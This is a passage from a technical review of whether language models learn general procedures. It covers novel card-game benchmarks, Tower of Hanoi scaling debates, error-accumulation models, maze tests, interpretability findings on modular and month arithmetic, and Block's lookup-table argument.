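where d is the advantage of cooperating, by the player's own standards, and k is the size of the stakes. If a selfish player has d = −0.5, its cooperation falls from 38 per cent at k = 1 to 0.7 per cent at k = 10. If a generous player has d = 0.5, its cooperation rises from 62 to 99.3 per cent. The result therefore fits models that value cooperation, or expect it to pay over later rounds, better than it fits selfish players of a single round. But the larger numbers may also have made the interrogation story seem more serious.

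A payoff test can measure generosity directly by changing the partner's payoffs while keeping the model's own the same. If the model's choice changes, it depends on the partner's payoffs and not only the model's own. Generosity is less of a problem in zero-sum games, because the players can't increase their combined payoff.

### Newly generated games

Altering a famous game still leaves much of it familiar. Shadarevian and colleagues avoid this by generating new zero-sum card games. Their program varies the deck, the hands, the betting rounds and the rules for revealing cards. It also discards badly formed games, such as those where one seat wins too often under random play. It kept 2,000 of 12,351 candidates, and the researchers chose 50 varied games from these for their benchmark.

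In one of these games, the deck has eight cards and each player holds three. Between betting rounds, a player may look at one of the opponent's cards, but has a 50 per cent chance of having to pay a chip. A hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king.

Shadarevian and colleagues ran more than 40,000 matches between their twelve models. They estimated each model's strength in chips per game relative to the average of the twelve. GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimate, 0.72 above average, and Claude Fable 5.1 was 0.45 above. The researchers added both in September 2026 and tested each against only a few opponents, so their exact ranks are uncertain. Llama 3.3 70B came last by a wide margin, 2.56 below average. It had cooperated perfectly in every version of Georgousis and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, which is another reason to doubt that the scores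 in that study reflected skill with payoffs.

The gap between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips per game over all 50 games and 5.6 on the eight most complex. Part of this increase came from larger stakes, but after adjusting for them, the gap on the complex games was still 1.35 times the gap over all games. Unreadable answers had little influence, since the program replaced at most 0.33 per cent of any model's moves with random ones.

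The models could also use new information about an opponent. When they played against fixed programs in a separate experiment, seeing the program's strategy raised their margin by about 0.7 chips per game. Larger reasoning budgets helped in all four model families tested, but the improvement was statistically significant in only one.

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a new game, but Shadarevian and colleagues point out that it could still use general strategic knowledge from other games. This knowledge could include narrow procedures that work in most card games, such as betting more with strong cards. The generated games also differ in rules, length and payoffs all at once, so a poor result does not show which of these caused the difficulty.

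The generator could also produce matched pairs. For example, a tester could change the three-point penalty for a king to a three-point bonus and leave every other rule alone. This would test a changed payoff in a game that has no famous answer. The pair would be useful only if it included decisions where the old choice is clearly wrong under the new scoring.

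## Existing language models facing larger puzzles

Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi makes the puzzle larger without changing its rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used it and three other puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* to test language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size. The researchers concluded that such models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning tasks. Critics soon replied that the failures came from the design of the test.

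### The Tower of Hanoi

The puzzle has three pegs and N disks of different sizes. All the disks start on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom, and the solver has to move them to the third peg. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one.

One method works for any number of disks. Move all but the largest disk to the middle peg, move the largest to the third peg, then move the others on top of it. Moving the smaller stack is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the same method solves it. With three disks, numbered from the smallest, the moves are:

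1. disk 1 to the third peg
2. disk 2 to the middle peg
3. disk 1 to the middle peg
4. disk 3 to the third peg
5. disk 1 to the first peg
6. disk 2 to the third peg
7. disk 1 to the third peg.

If N − 1 disks take L moves, N disks take 2L + 1. The shortest solution therefore has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight, 1,023 for ten and 4,095 for twelve.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made a solution a failure. Solutions did not have to be the shortest possible.

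With its reasoning mode on, Claude solved nearly every five-disk puzzle. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the method into the prompt as pseudocode barely changed the size at which they failed. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that the models have trouble carrying out a procedure, not only finding one.

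### Output limits

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that the full list of moves becomes too long to write. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for twelve disks (40,950 tokens) but not thirteen (81,910). Some models also stopped before reaching the limit. One wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Such an answer is an output failure and gives no information about the missing moves.

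In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than twelve disks and pointed to where the first mistakes occurred. The first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. Because these mistakes came so early, running out of space does not explain them.

Two follow-up studies also found failures that the limit cannot explain. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) tested puzzles of up to eight disks and allowed 30,000 tokens. No answer was cut short, but the success rate still collapsed, although they ran each test only once. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the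 position it had reached. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that output limits are only part of the problem. But solving the puzzle in steps does not reduce the number of moves the model must get right. With eight disks, it can still make a mistake on any of 255 moves, whether it writes them in one reply or in fifty.

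### River crossings without a solution

In the river-crossing puzzle, N actors and their N agents have to cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues originally used a three-person boat in all the larger puzzles. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that size, so the models scored zero on those puzzles because they had no solution.

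Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases. They replied that most models had already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which takes only 11 crossings. However, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with that puzzle. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

The boat's capacity affects the puzzle's difficulty more than the number of pairs does. If the boat holds four people, one pair can take each of the other pairs across in turn and come back for the next. Every actor is always with their own agent, so the rule is never broken. For 100 pairs this takes 99 crossings out and 98 back, a total of 197. If the boat holds only three, two pairs cannot travel together and the solver has to split them up. A procedure that only ferries whole pairs would therefore solve puzzles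 of any size with the larger boat but fail on much smaller ones with the smaller boat, so the success with 100 pairs is weak evidence of a general procedure.

### How small errors add up

If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the whole N-disk puzzle with probability p raised to the power 2ᴺ − 1, the number of moves required. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per move, this gives 77 per cent for eight disks, 36 per cent for ten and 2 per cent for twelve. Accuracy can therefore drop sharply as disks are added, even if the model's procedure stays the same.

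The fall is steep because solving a puzzle with one more disk means solving the smaller puzzle twice and making one extra move. Each added disk therefore roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves 90 per cent of puzzles at one size will solve about 81 per cent at the next, then 66, 43, 18 and 3. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18 per cent of its eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine, which fits the end of this sequence.

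Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the collapse. A language model normally draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always take the most probable token, it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. The random draws therefore did not cause the collapse, but accumulated errors still might have. A model that always takes its most probable token can still be wrong in a small share of positions, and a longer solution includes more of those positions.

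The position of the first error is a better test. If the error rate is 1 per cent per move, the first error comes at move 100 on average, a tenth of the way through a ten-disk solution. An accumulation of small slips would therefore also produce the early errors that answer Lawsen's objection. Adding disks should barely change the position of the first error. For failed attempts, the expected average is about move 79 with eight disks, because the solution often ends before an error occurs, and about move 100 with ten or twelve.

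The data only partly fit this. The first error did come later with ten disks than with eight, but with twelve disks Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed before move 50. If these figures are averages over 25 attempts, chance probably doesn't explain the drop. Claude's results with few disks don't fit either. An average first error near move 50 in eight-disk puzzles implies an error rate of about 2 per cent per move. At that rate a model would solve only 53 per cent of five-disk puzzles, but Claude solved nearly all of them.

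So the error rate per move probably rose with the size of the puzzle. One possible reason is that a model can write out and correct a list of 31 moves several times in its reasoning, but this is much harder with 255 moves. The model may also have used a different method on the larger puzzles.

### Errors that build up over a long answer

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention build up as the text gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions q in which an error can push the answer. When q = 2, it simplifies to

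accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task, here the number of moves. The table compares this formula, with r = 1/4,000, with a constant error rate of 0.72 per cent. These values are invented so that both give the same accuracy at six disks.

| Disks | Moves | Constant error rate | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 80% | 98% |
| 6 | 63 | 63% | 63% |
| 7 | 127 | 40% | 22% |
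| 8 | 255 | 16% | 6% |
| 9 | 511 | 2% | 2% |

When errors build up, the same procedure can succeed almost every time with five disks and fail almost every time with eight, which is closer to what Claude did.

Raju and Netrapalli's own Tower of Hanoi test separates the length of the answer from the size of the puzzle. The puzzle always had ten disks, and only the number of opening moves the model had to write varied. They also numbered the disks in random order, so that a memorised list of moves would be wrong, and included in the prompt a simple rule for choosing each disk. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all became less accurate as the list got longer. Since the number of disks never changed, the drop in accuracy cannot be explained by a bigger puzzle needing a procedure the models lacked.

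The formula fitted most of the eight tasks well, although a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many steady declines. The exception was ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy changed erratically as the numbers got longer. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different algorithms at different lengths. When the prompt made it add digit by digit, the formula fitted. An erratic curve may therefore be a better sign than a steep curve that a model is changing its procedure.

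### Voting on every move

If errors are rare and do not repeat, a tester can remove them by asking the same question several times. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this for every move of a 20-disk puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In each request, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position. A program discarded badly formatted or very long replies and collected answers until one was three votes ahead. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

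If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right answer wins the vote with probability

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³).

At p = 0.999, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is about one in a thousand. Without voting, a perfect solution would be practically impossible. In preliminary tests, the error rate per move hardly changed as Meyerson and colleagues added disks, and two runs on the same 10,000 moves had no errors in common.

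GPT-4.1-mini could therefore apply a stated rule to positions from a very large puzzle. It did not have to find the rule itself. The surrounding program stored each position and passed it on, so the model also did not have to keep track of the disks through a million moves.

Voting is less effective when a model keeps making the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested this in *LEAD* using Checkers Jumping, in which the solver swaps N red and N blue pieces on a row with one empty space. The shortest solution has (N + 1)² − 1 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but with twelve or more pieces of each colour it was wrong more than half the time in a few positions. In those positions, more votes make the wrong move more likely to win. With voting, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76 per cent of attempts with eleven pieces of each colour and 16 per cent with twelve. In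 Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to twelve disks, its errors were spread evenly, and it was wrong at most 8 per cent of the time in any position.

A narrow procedure would produce errors that recur whenever the model sees the same position. Repeating single positions can therefore distinguish a gap in the procedure from occasional slips, which a score for the whole puzzle cannot do. It may still be possible to close the gap. When o4-mini's votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had it work out the next eight moves instead of one, and it then solved 76 per cent of attempts with thirteen pieces of each colour. GPT-5.2 and other models had trouble in largely different positions, so the puzzle itself does not make those moves impossible.

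### Programs and tools

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give firm figures. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models had probably seen standard programs for these puzzles during training, so writing one is weak evidence about their reasoning.

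The program works for any number of disks, but a model could have memorised its text. Asking for 50 disks instead of 15 would not reveal this, because the same program solves both. A better test would change the puzzle so that the standard program fails. For example, the disks could start in a legal arrangement spread over all three pegs, whereas the standard program assumes they start in a single stack.

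Allowing a model to use tools, write code or reason for longer changes what it has to do, and therefore what a larger puzzle tests:

| What the tester allows | What the model still has to do | Effect of adding disks |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate list of moves | Find or recall the method and track every disk | More moves to get right |
| Long reasoning before the list | The same, with room to search and check | More to check, until the budget runs out |
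| One move per request, with the position and strategy supplied | Apply the strategy to one position | Little change in each request, but many more requests |
| A program that the tester runs | Find or recall the method and write it as code | Almost none |

Access to a tool does not always help. Su and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time in a simulator that showed the new position and blocked illegal moves. Both models did worse than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they often went in loops. In Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' study, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns. They also got stuck in loops, and began to struggle with only four disks.

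Loops are hard to explain as isolated mistakes. A player who can choose the best move from any legal position would recover from a mistake, since the current position is visible, but one who knows only the usual sequence from the starting position would not know how to continue after leaving it. Unlike Meyerson and colleagues, Su and colleagues included the full history of moves in each prompt, so the growing text may also have contributed to the loops.

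### Equivalence chains and logic proofs

In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues extended the size test to nine kinds of puzzle in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Accuracy often fell by more than 50 per cent once the puzzles passed a certain size, which varied by kind. They expected a model that reasons algorithmically to decline gradually, and took abrupt drops as a sign of pattern matching. But their paper also contains the formula for accumulated errors in the Tower of Hanoi, which predicts an abrupt drop for a model that uses the right algorithm throughout.

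Simpler problems make it easier to separate the size of a problem from the number of steps. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, gave models a list of equalities between variables and asked whether two of the variables were equal. For example, a = b and b = c imply a = c, a chain of two links. Every pair of variables had the same probability of appearing in the list, which the researchers varied for problems of up to 144 variables. The table shows each model's highest error rate at 144 variables.

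| Model | Highest error rate, 144 variables |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and V3.2, without reasoning | over 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | about 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | about 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | about 1% |

Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong on 4 per cent of pairs joined by a single link, 58 per cent of those joined by two and about 85 per cent of those joined by three. Zheng and colleagues call the last figure near-random, but guessing on a yes-or-no question would give an error rate of about 50 per cent. The scores look more like the result of answering "no" unless the list contains the equality itself. That narrow procedure would be right about single links and wrong about every longer chain.

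DeepSeek-R1's error rate rose about twentyfold, from 0.04 per cent for three links to 0.78 per cent for seven. If every link carried the same small risk, the rate would have only slightly more than doubled. It may have risen faster because the model has to search through more possibilities to find a longer chain. Errors were most common when the list had few enough equalities for the chains to be long. Adding equalities makes the prompt longer but also creates shortcuts, so the problems with the longest prompts were not the hardest.

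In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue that very large Tower of Hanoi puzzles test bookkeeping more than reasoning. Their benchmark uses logic problems that fit on a few pages but have no standard method of solution, and a program checks each step of the model's proof. On one proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35 per cent, DeepSeek 3.1 49 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94 per cent. On a harder task, o3 scored 22 per cent and o4-mini 6 per cent.

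Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write a faulty step that they reject when shown it on its own. As in the Tower of Hanoi, a model can apply a rule correctly to a single step and still break it in a longer answer.

### Mazes shown as pictures

Size tests on mazes raise the question of which ability a high score measures. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, showed models pictures of 100 mazes, mostly between 5×5 and 13×13 cells, and asked for the shortest route or for a statement that none existed. In tests from March and April 2026, the reasoning setting made an enormous difference:

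| Mazes solved out of 100 | No reasoning | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8 | 49 | 51 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79 with its default settings, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 on its low setting. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off. Gemini 3 Flash used a median of 7,861 hidden reasoning tokens per maze, which may explain why it did much better on the equality problems than the models Zheng and colleagues grouped it with.

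Rodríguez Salgado argues that these scores do not show visual planning. Where the reasoning was visible, the models turned the picture into a grid of text and then tried routes through it step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so even when the prompt told it not to. Its score on the low setting rose from 2 to 80 when it was given the correct text grid instead of the picture, and Claude Opus 4.7's rose from 31 to 90. Most of their failures had therefore come from misreading the picture. The evidence for the GPT models is less direct because their reasoning was hidden.

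A model that solves mazes by searching a text grid may lack human-like vision but still use a general procedure. Breadth-first search, for example, explores every cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on. It finds the shortest route in any maze, regardless of size, as long as the model has enough tokens to finish. It also works in mazes with loops, unlike the dead-end filling that one of the small maze networks appeared to use.

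In April 2026, GPT-5.5 on medium solved only four of ten harder mazes of 20×20 cells. This result does not show what current models can do, because OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. It is also a poor measure of GPT-5.5. Three of the four mazes it solved had no route, so a model that always answered "no route" would have got them right too, and two of its failures ran into a limit of 8,192 output tokens.

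In three other failures, GPT-5.5 gave the correct length, but its route was not among the benchmark's answers. The benchmark stores at most 50 shortest routes for each maze and accepts no others. A maze with six separate choices between two equally short ways has 64 shortest routes, so some of GPT-5.5's answers may have been correct. A program could check them by following each route through the maze, as Shojaee and colleagues' simulator did with the disk moves.

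## Evidence from inside trained networks

Changing the payoffs or the problem size can't distinguish two procedures that give the same answer to every test problem. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also look for the procedure itself. They check whether the activations, the numbers the model computes between its input and its answer, contain the intermediate results that a proposed procedure needs.

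### Reading activations and altering them

Adding 68 and 57 column by column produces a carry from the units column. To look for carries in a network, researchers record its activations on many sums and train a probe, like the one in the Knights and Knaves study, to predict from those activations whether there was a carry. If the probe predicts accurately on new sums, the activations contain this information.

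Even when a probe detects a property inside a network, the network may not use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that a probe can pick up something that only correlates with the property, or information that later layers do not use. A complex enough probe can also fit noise. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels.

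A striking pattern in the activations is even weaker evidence. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several types of network on the same text and examined how they represented the numbers from 0 to 999. All the representations had a component that repeated every ten numbers, as if the networks had learned about last digits. This component was stronger in an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, than in a transformer. But a probe predicted the last digit from the LSTM's representations no better than chance, while it scored 85 on the transformer's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the text had the same repeating pattern.

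Researchers can test whether the network uses the information in its activations by altering them. In activation patching, they run the network on one input and replace some of its activations with those from another input. For example, they might run it on 68 + 57 but replace the activations that seem to hold the carry from the units column with those from 61 + 52, which has no such carry. If the network adds column by column and uses this carry, its answer should change from 125 to 115.

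This is stronger evidence than a probe's success because the input stays the same and only the proposed intermediate result changes. The procedure also predicts a particular wrong answer, 115, which few explanations predict, whereas damage to almost any part of a network can lower its accuracy. If the answer stays at 125, the result is less clear because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a network may hold the same information in several places, so the altered copy might have been one of many.

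### Symbolic mechanisms in small models

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, compared behaviour and mechanism in the same models. They trained small transformers to complete patterns. Each prompt gave three example tokens that followed the rule ABA or ABB, then two query tokens, and the model had to supply the third. For example, the query "dog fork" should continue with "dog" after "cat spoon cat", and with "fork" after "cat spoon spoon", although the real tokens were arbitrary. A general procedure compares the example's third token with its first two and copies the query token from the matching position.

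The third token reveals the rule, so Li and Webb intervened there. They averaged the activations at that position over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts, then subtracted the ABA average from the ABB average. Adding this difference to the activations for an ABA prompt should make the model continue as if the rule were ABB, even though the prompt's tokens are unchanged. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives the correct answer under the opposite rule.

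Li and Webb measured the flip rate when each model first reached 95 per cent accuracy. It was 0 per cent with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5 per cent with 100, and close to 100 per cent with 500 or more. With the 100-token vocabulary, training on ten rules instead of two raised the flip rate from 5 to 95 per cent. The models therefore differed greatly in their internal workings, although their accuracy was almost the same.

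A single model could also change its method without a change in its accuracy. With the two smallest vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply long after accuracy had levelled off. A 12-layer model with a 50-token vocabulary took about 6.5 times as many training steps to reach this rise as to learn the task. A two-layer model already had a flip rate of 96 per cent by the time it was accurate. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small to learn the statistical shortcut that the larger model used at first.

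Li and Webb also varied the training bias, the share of tokens that appeared in only one role during training. With full bias, for example, animals might always play role A and utensils role B. At test time, they reversed these roles. The flip rate fell from 98 per cent without bias to nearly zero with full bias, although accuracy on prompts with the familiar roles stayed near perfect. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, accuracy on the reversed prompts fell along with the flip rate. Models with larger vocabularies handled reversed prompts well at every level of bias.

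The reversed prompts rule out only some shortcuts. The table compares the general procedure with two shortcuts that would work on every fully biased training prompt.

| Method | Familiar roles: cat spoon cat, dog fork | All roles reversed: spoon cat spoon, fork dog | Only the query reversed: cat spoon cat, fork dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the third token with the first two | dog | fork | fork |
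| If the third token is an animal, copy the first query token; otherwise copy the second | dog | dog (wrong) | fork |
| Copy the query token of the same kind as the third token | dog | fork | dog (wrong) |

The larger-vocabulary models' success on reversed prompts is therefore consistent with both the general procedure and a narrow one that matches animals with animals. Reversing only the query would distinguish between the two. A low flip rate shows only that this intervention did not make the model switch rules, not which method the model used.

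In ABA prompts, the query token in role A is always the right answer, so a probe of the model's activations that succeeds on these prompts could be detecting either the role or the answer. To separate the two, Li and Webb trained probes on one rule and tested them on the other. The probes' predictions always matched the role in the first five of the twelve layers and the answer in the last five. The model seems to identify the roles first and then use the rule to select a token.

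The results did not depend on the transformer design. A plain network without attention reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs, though Li and Webb do not know how it implements the rule. On a second task, in which the model had to remember which attribute belonged to which name, full bias also lowered the flip rate, but only from 100 to 44 per cent.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Different procedures behind the same answers are easier to see in arithmetic. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so with 12 hours, 8 + 6 = 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) describes two methods that networks might use for it. Both place each number on a circle, with 30° between neighbours in the 12-hour example.

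The Clock method adds the angles. The number 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, so their sum is 420°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 60°, which is the position of 2.

The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers:

1. On a circle of radius 1, 8 is at (−0.50, −0.87) and 6 is at (−1, 0), so the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43).
2. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre that runs from 30° to 210°.
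3. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on this line, including 0 and 2, and 5 and 9. The answer is therefore 2.

Both methods give each possible answer c a score and choose the highest. If w is the angle between neighbours, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

For 8 + 6, the Clock gives the answer 2 a score of 1 and the next-best answers, 1 and 3, a score of 0.87. The Pizza gives them 0.87 and 0.75. The extra factor scales all the scores by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest unless it is zero, which happens when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. For 8 + 2, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, so every answer ties at zero.

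Zhong and colleagues trained networks on the numbers from 0 to 58. With 59 positions, no two numbers are exactly opposite, so the two methods agree on all 3,481 sums in exact arithmetic. The networks they compared were also 100 per cent accurate. But the Pizza's factor is only about 0.03 for numbers 29 apart, so a little noise could change the answer.

The networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a network without ordinary attention, its accuracy fell to 33 per cent, and it failed completely at particular distances between the two numbers, as expected of the Pizza algorithm. With three circles, its accuracy was 91 per cent. A network with ordinary attention, which they classified as a Clock, showed no such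 dependence on distance, a difference that no test of the complete networks' answers would have found.

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) tested a similar account by keeping or removing Fourier components, the repeating patterns that form such circles. Small models still solved modular arithmetic when the researchers kept only five of these components and the average activation in the layers they altered. Removing the same five and keeping everything else destroyed the models' performance, so the five components were necessary as well as sufficient.

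Later work disputes whether the Clock and Pizza networks use different methods. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues studied hundreds of networks and found that both designs arrange pairs of numbers in nearly the same disc, the one formed by the Pizza's midpoints. Even Zhong and colleagues' published Clock network did this. A design that receives the two numbers side by side arranged the pairs on a doughnut-shaped surface instead. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes Clocks and Pizzas as versions of one algorithm, though they differ in the details.

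The number of procedures depends partly on how detailed the description is. The details can still matter for predicting failures, since the two published networks responded differently when circles were removed. Even networks of the same design may differ, because the random starting point determines which Fourier components a network uses, according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026).

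### Heuristics and sums in language models

The evidence for the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models comes from interventions as well as from the patterns that neurons respond to. When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, such as those that respond when the first number is even, accuracy on the problems it should help with fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy on other problems fell less. No single heuristic was essential, because several others supported the same answer.

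The account explained errors less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected a model to fail when too few heuristics applied, but more of the relevant neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right. These neurons supported the correct answer only slightly less strongly on the failed problems.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) finds that language models represent numbers on a helix, a spiral that combines circles with a straight line, and argues that three models add by a version of the Clock.

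*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that a readable structure inside a model can easily suggest the wrong procedure. When asked which month is six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle, which might suggest that it finds the answer by moving six places around that circle.

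Feucht and colleagues showed this by patching activations between additions and month questions in both directions. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer "February" to questions about other months, and activations from the question about August made it answer "14" to unrelated additions. Patching from month questions into additions produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases. It also distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March.

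The intervention also showed which step was failing. For offsets of up to a year, the model answered 82 per cent of month questions correctly, and most of its errors came when the answer passed December. Feucht and colleagues took activations from questions it had got wrong, such as the month twenty months after October, and patched them into ordinary additions. In 63 per cent of these cases the model produced the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. It could add but had trouble converting the sum to a month, which the wrong answers alone would not have revealed.

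These results also suggest how heuristics and circles might be related. In one layer, 28 neurons carry out much of the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They form groups that each track the sum on a circle of a different length, such as 2, 5 or 10. A neuron that responds to even sums looks like a simple heuristic on its own, but combining several circles can identify the sum. The numbers 14 and 24 share the same position on circles of length 2, 5 and 10, so distinguishing them requires another circle, such as one of length 20.

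The circle lengths that Feucht and colleagues recovered were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Since all six divide 100, 14 and 114 fall at the same point on every circle. This fits the patched model's tendency to add 100 to the expected sum. A procedure that relied only on these circles would work for small sums and fail on larger ones.

### Limits of internal explanations

A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains only 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in that behaviour. Components outside the circuit may handle unusual cases, which matter most for transfer. Nikankin and colleagues' circuit accounted for 96 per cent of performance, but they found and evaluated it only on problems the model had answered correctly.

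An explanation can also fit familiar inputs and still be wrong. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training texts mention only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that responds to "doctor" would behave identically on these texts to one that responds to "male", so the two explanations, like addition and quaddition, would differ only on new cases. Lee and colleagues also cite a real example, in which a feature linked to refusing requests in chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text.

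They argue that claims about mechanisms should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The Pizza account meets the last standard well, because it predicts which pairs of numbers a network with one circle will get wrong. Dead-end filling likewise predicted the maze networks' wrong answers on mazes with loops, without anyone looking inside the networks.

Researchers have found the clearest mechanisms in small networks trained on a single task. Li and Webb's transformers have about 90 million parameters and reproduce only part of what other researchers found in large language models. They contain the components that infer a rule from an example, but they apply the rule to the query differently. Feucht and colleagues studied a much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, but they used short questions with one-step answers, not a long calculation such as solving a matrix game.

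Researchers could use the same approach to study changed payoffs. If a model solves matching pennies by making the opponent's average payoff the same for both actions, they could look for the activations that represent one payoff and edit them so that they represent 2 instead of 1, without changing the prompt. The model's probability for the first action should then move from 1/2 to 2/5. Repeating the intervention on larger matrices and unfamiliar payoffs would show whether the model still uses this mechanism or a different one.

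## The argument from a test score to a learned procedure

Researchers can rarely trace a long calculation inside a large language model, so most claims about what such a model has learned rest on its test scores. The argument usually runs like this:

1. A memorised mapping would fail this test.
2. A general procedure would pass it.
3. Nothing else explains the score.
4. Therefore a model that passes has learned the general procedure, and a model that fails has not.

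If the model passes, concluding that it learned a general procedure assumes that memorisation was certain to fail and that there is no other explanation. If the model fails, concluding that it did not learn one assumes only that a general procedure would have passed. Each of these assumptions has exceptions, so a score can make either conclusion more or less probable but cannot prove it.

### Lookup tables and limited storage

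In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any hour-long test by typed conversation. Its programmers list every conversation that can be typed in an hour and keep those in which one side always replies sensibly. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the words typed so far and types the next line of that conversation. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking. A table of solved games would likewise pass every test on games up to the largest size in the table.

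One objection is that the table is impossibly large. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that his argument concerns the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. But a tester is asking about an actual model, which needs room to store its answers.

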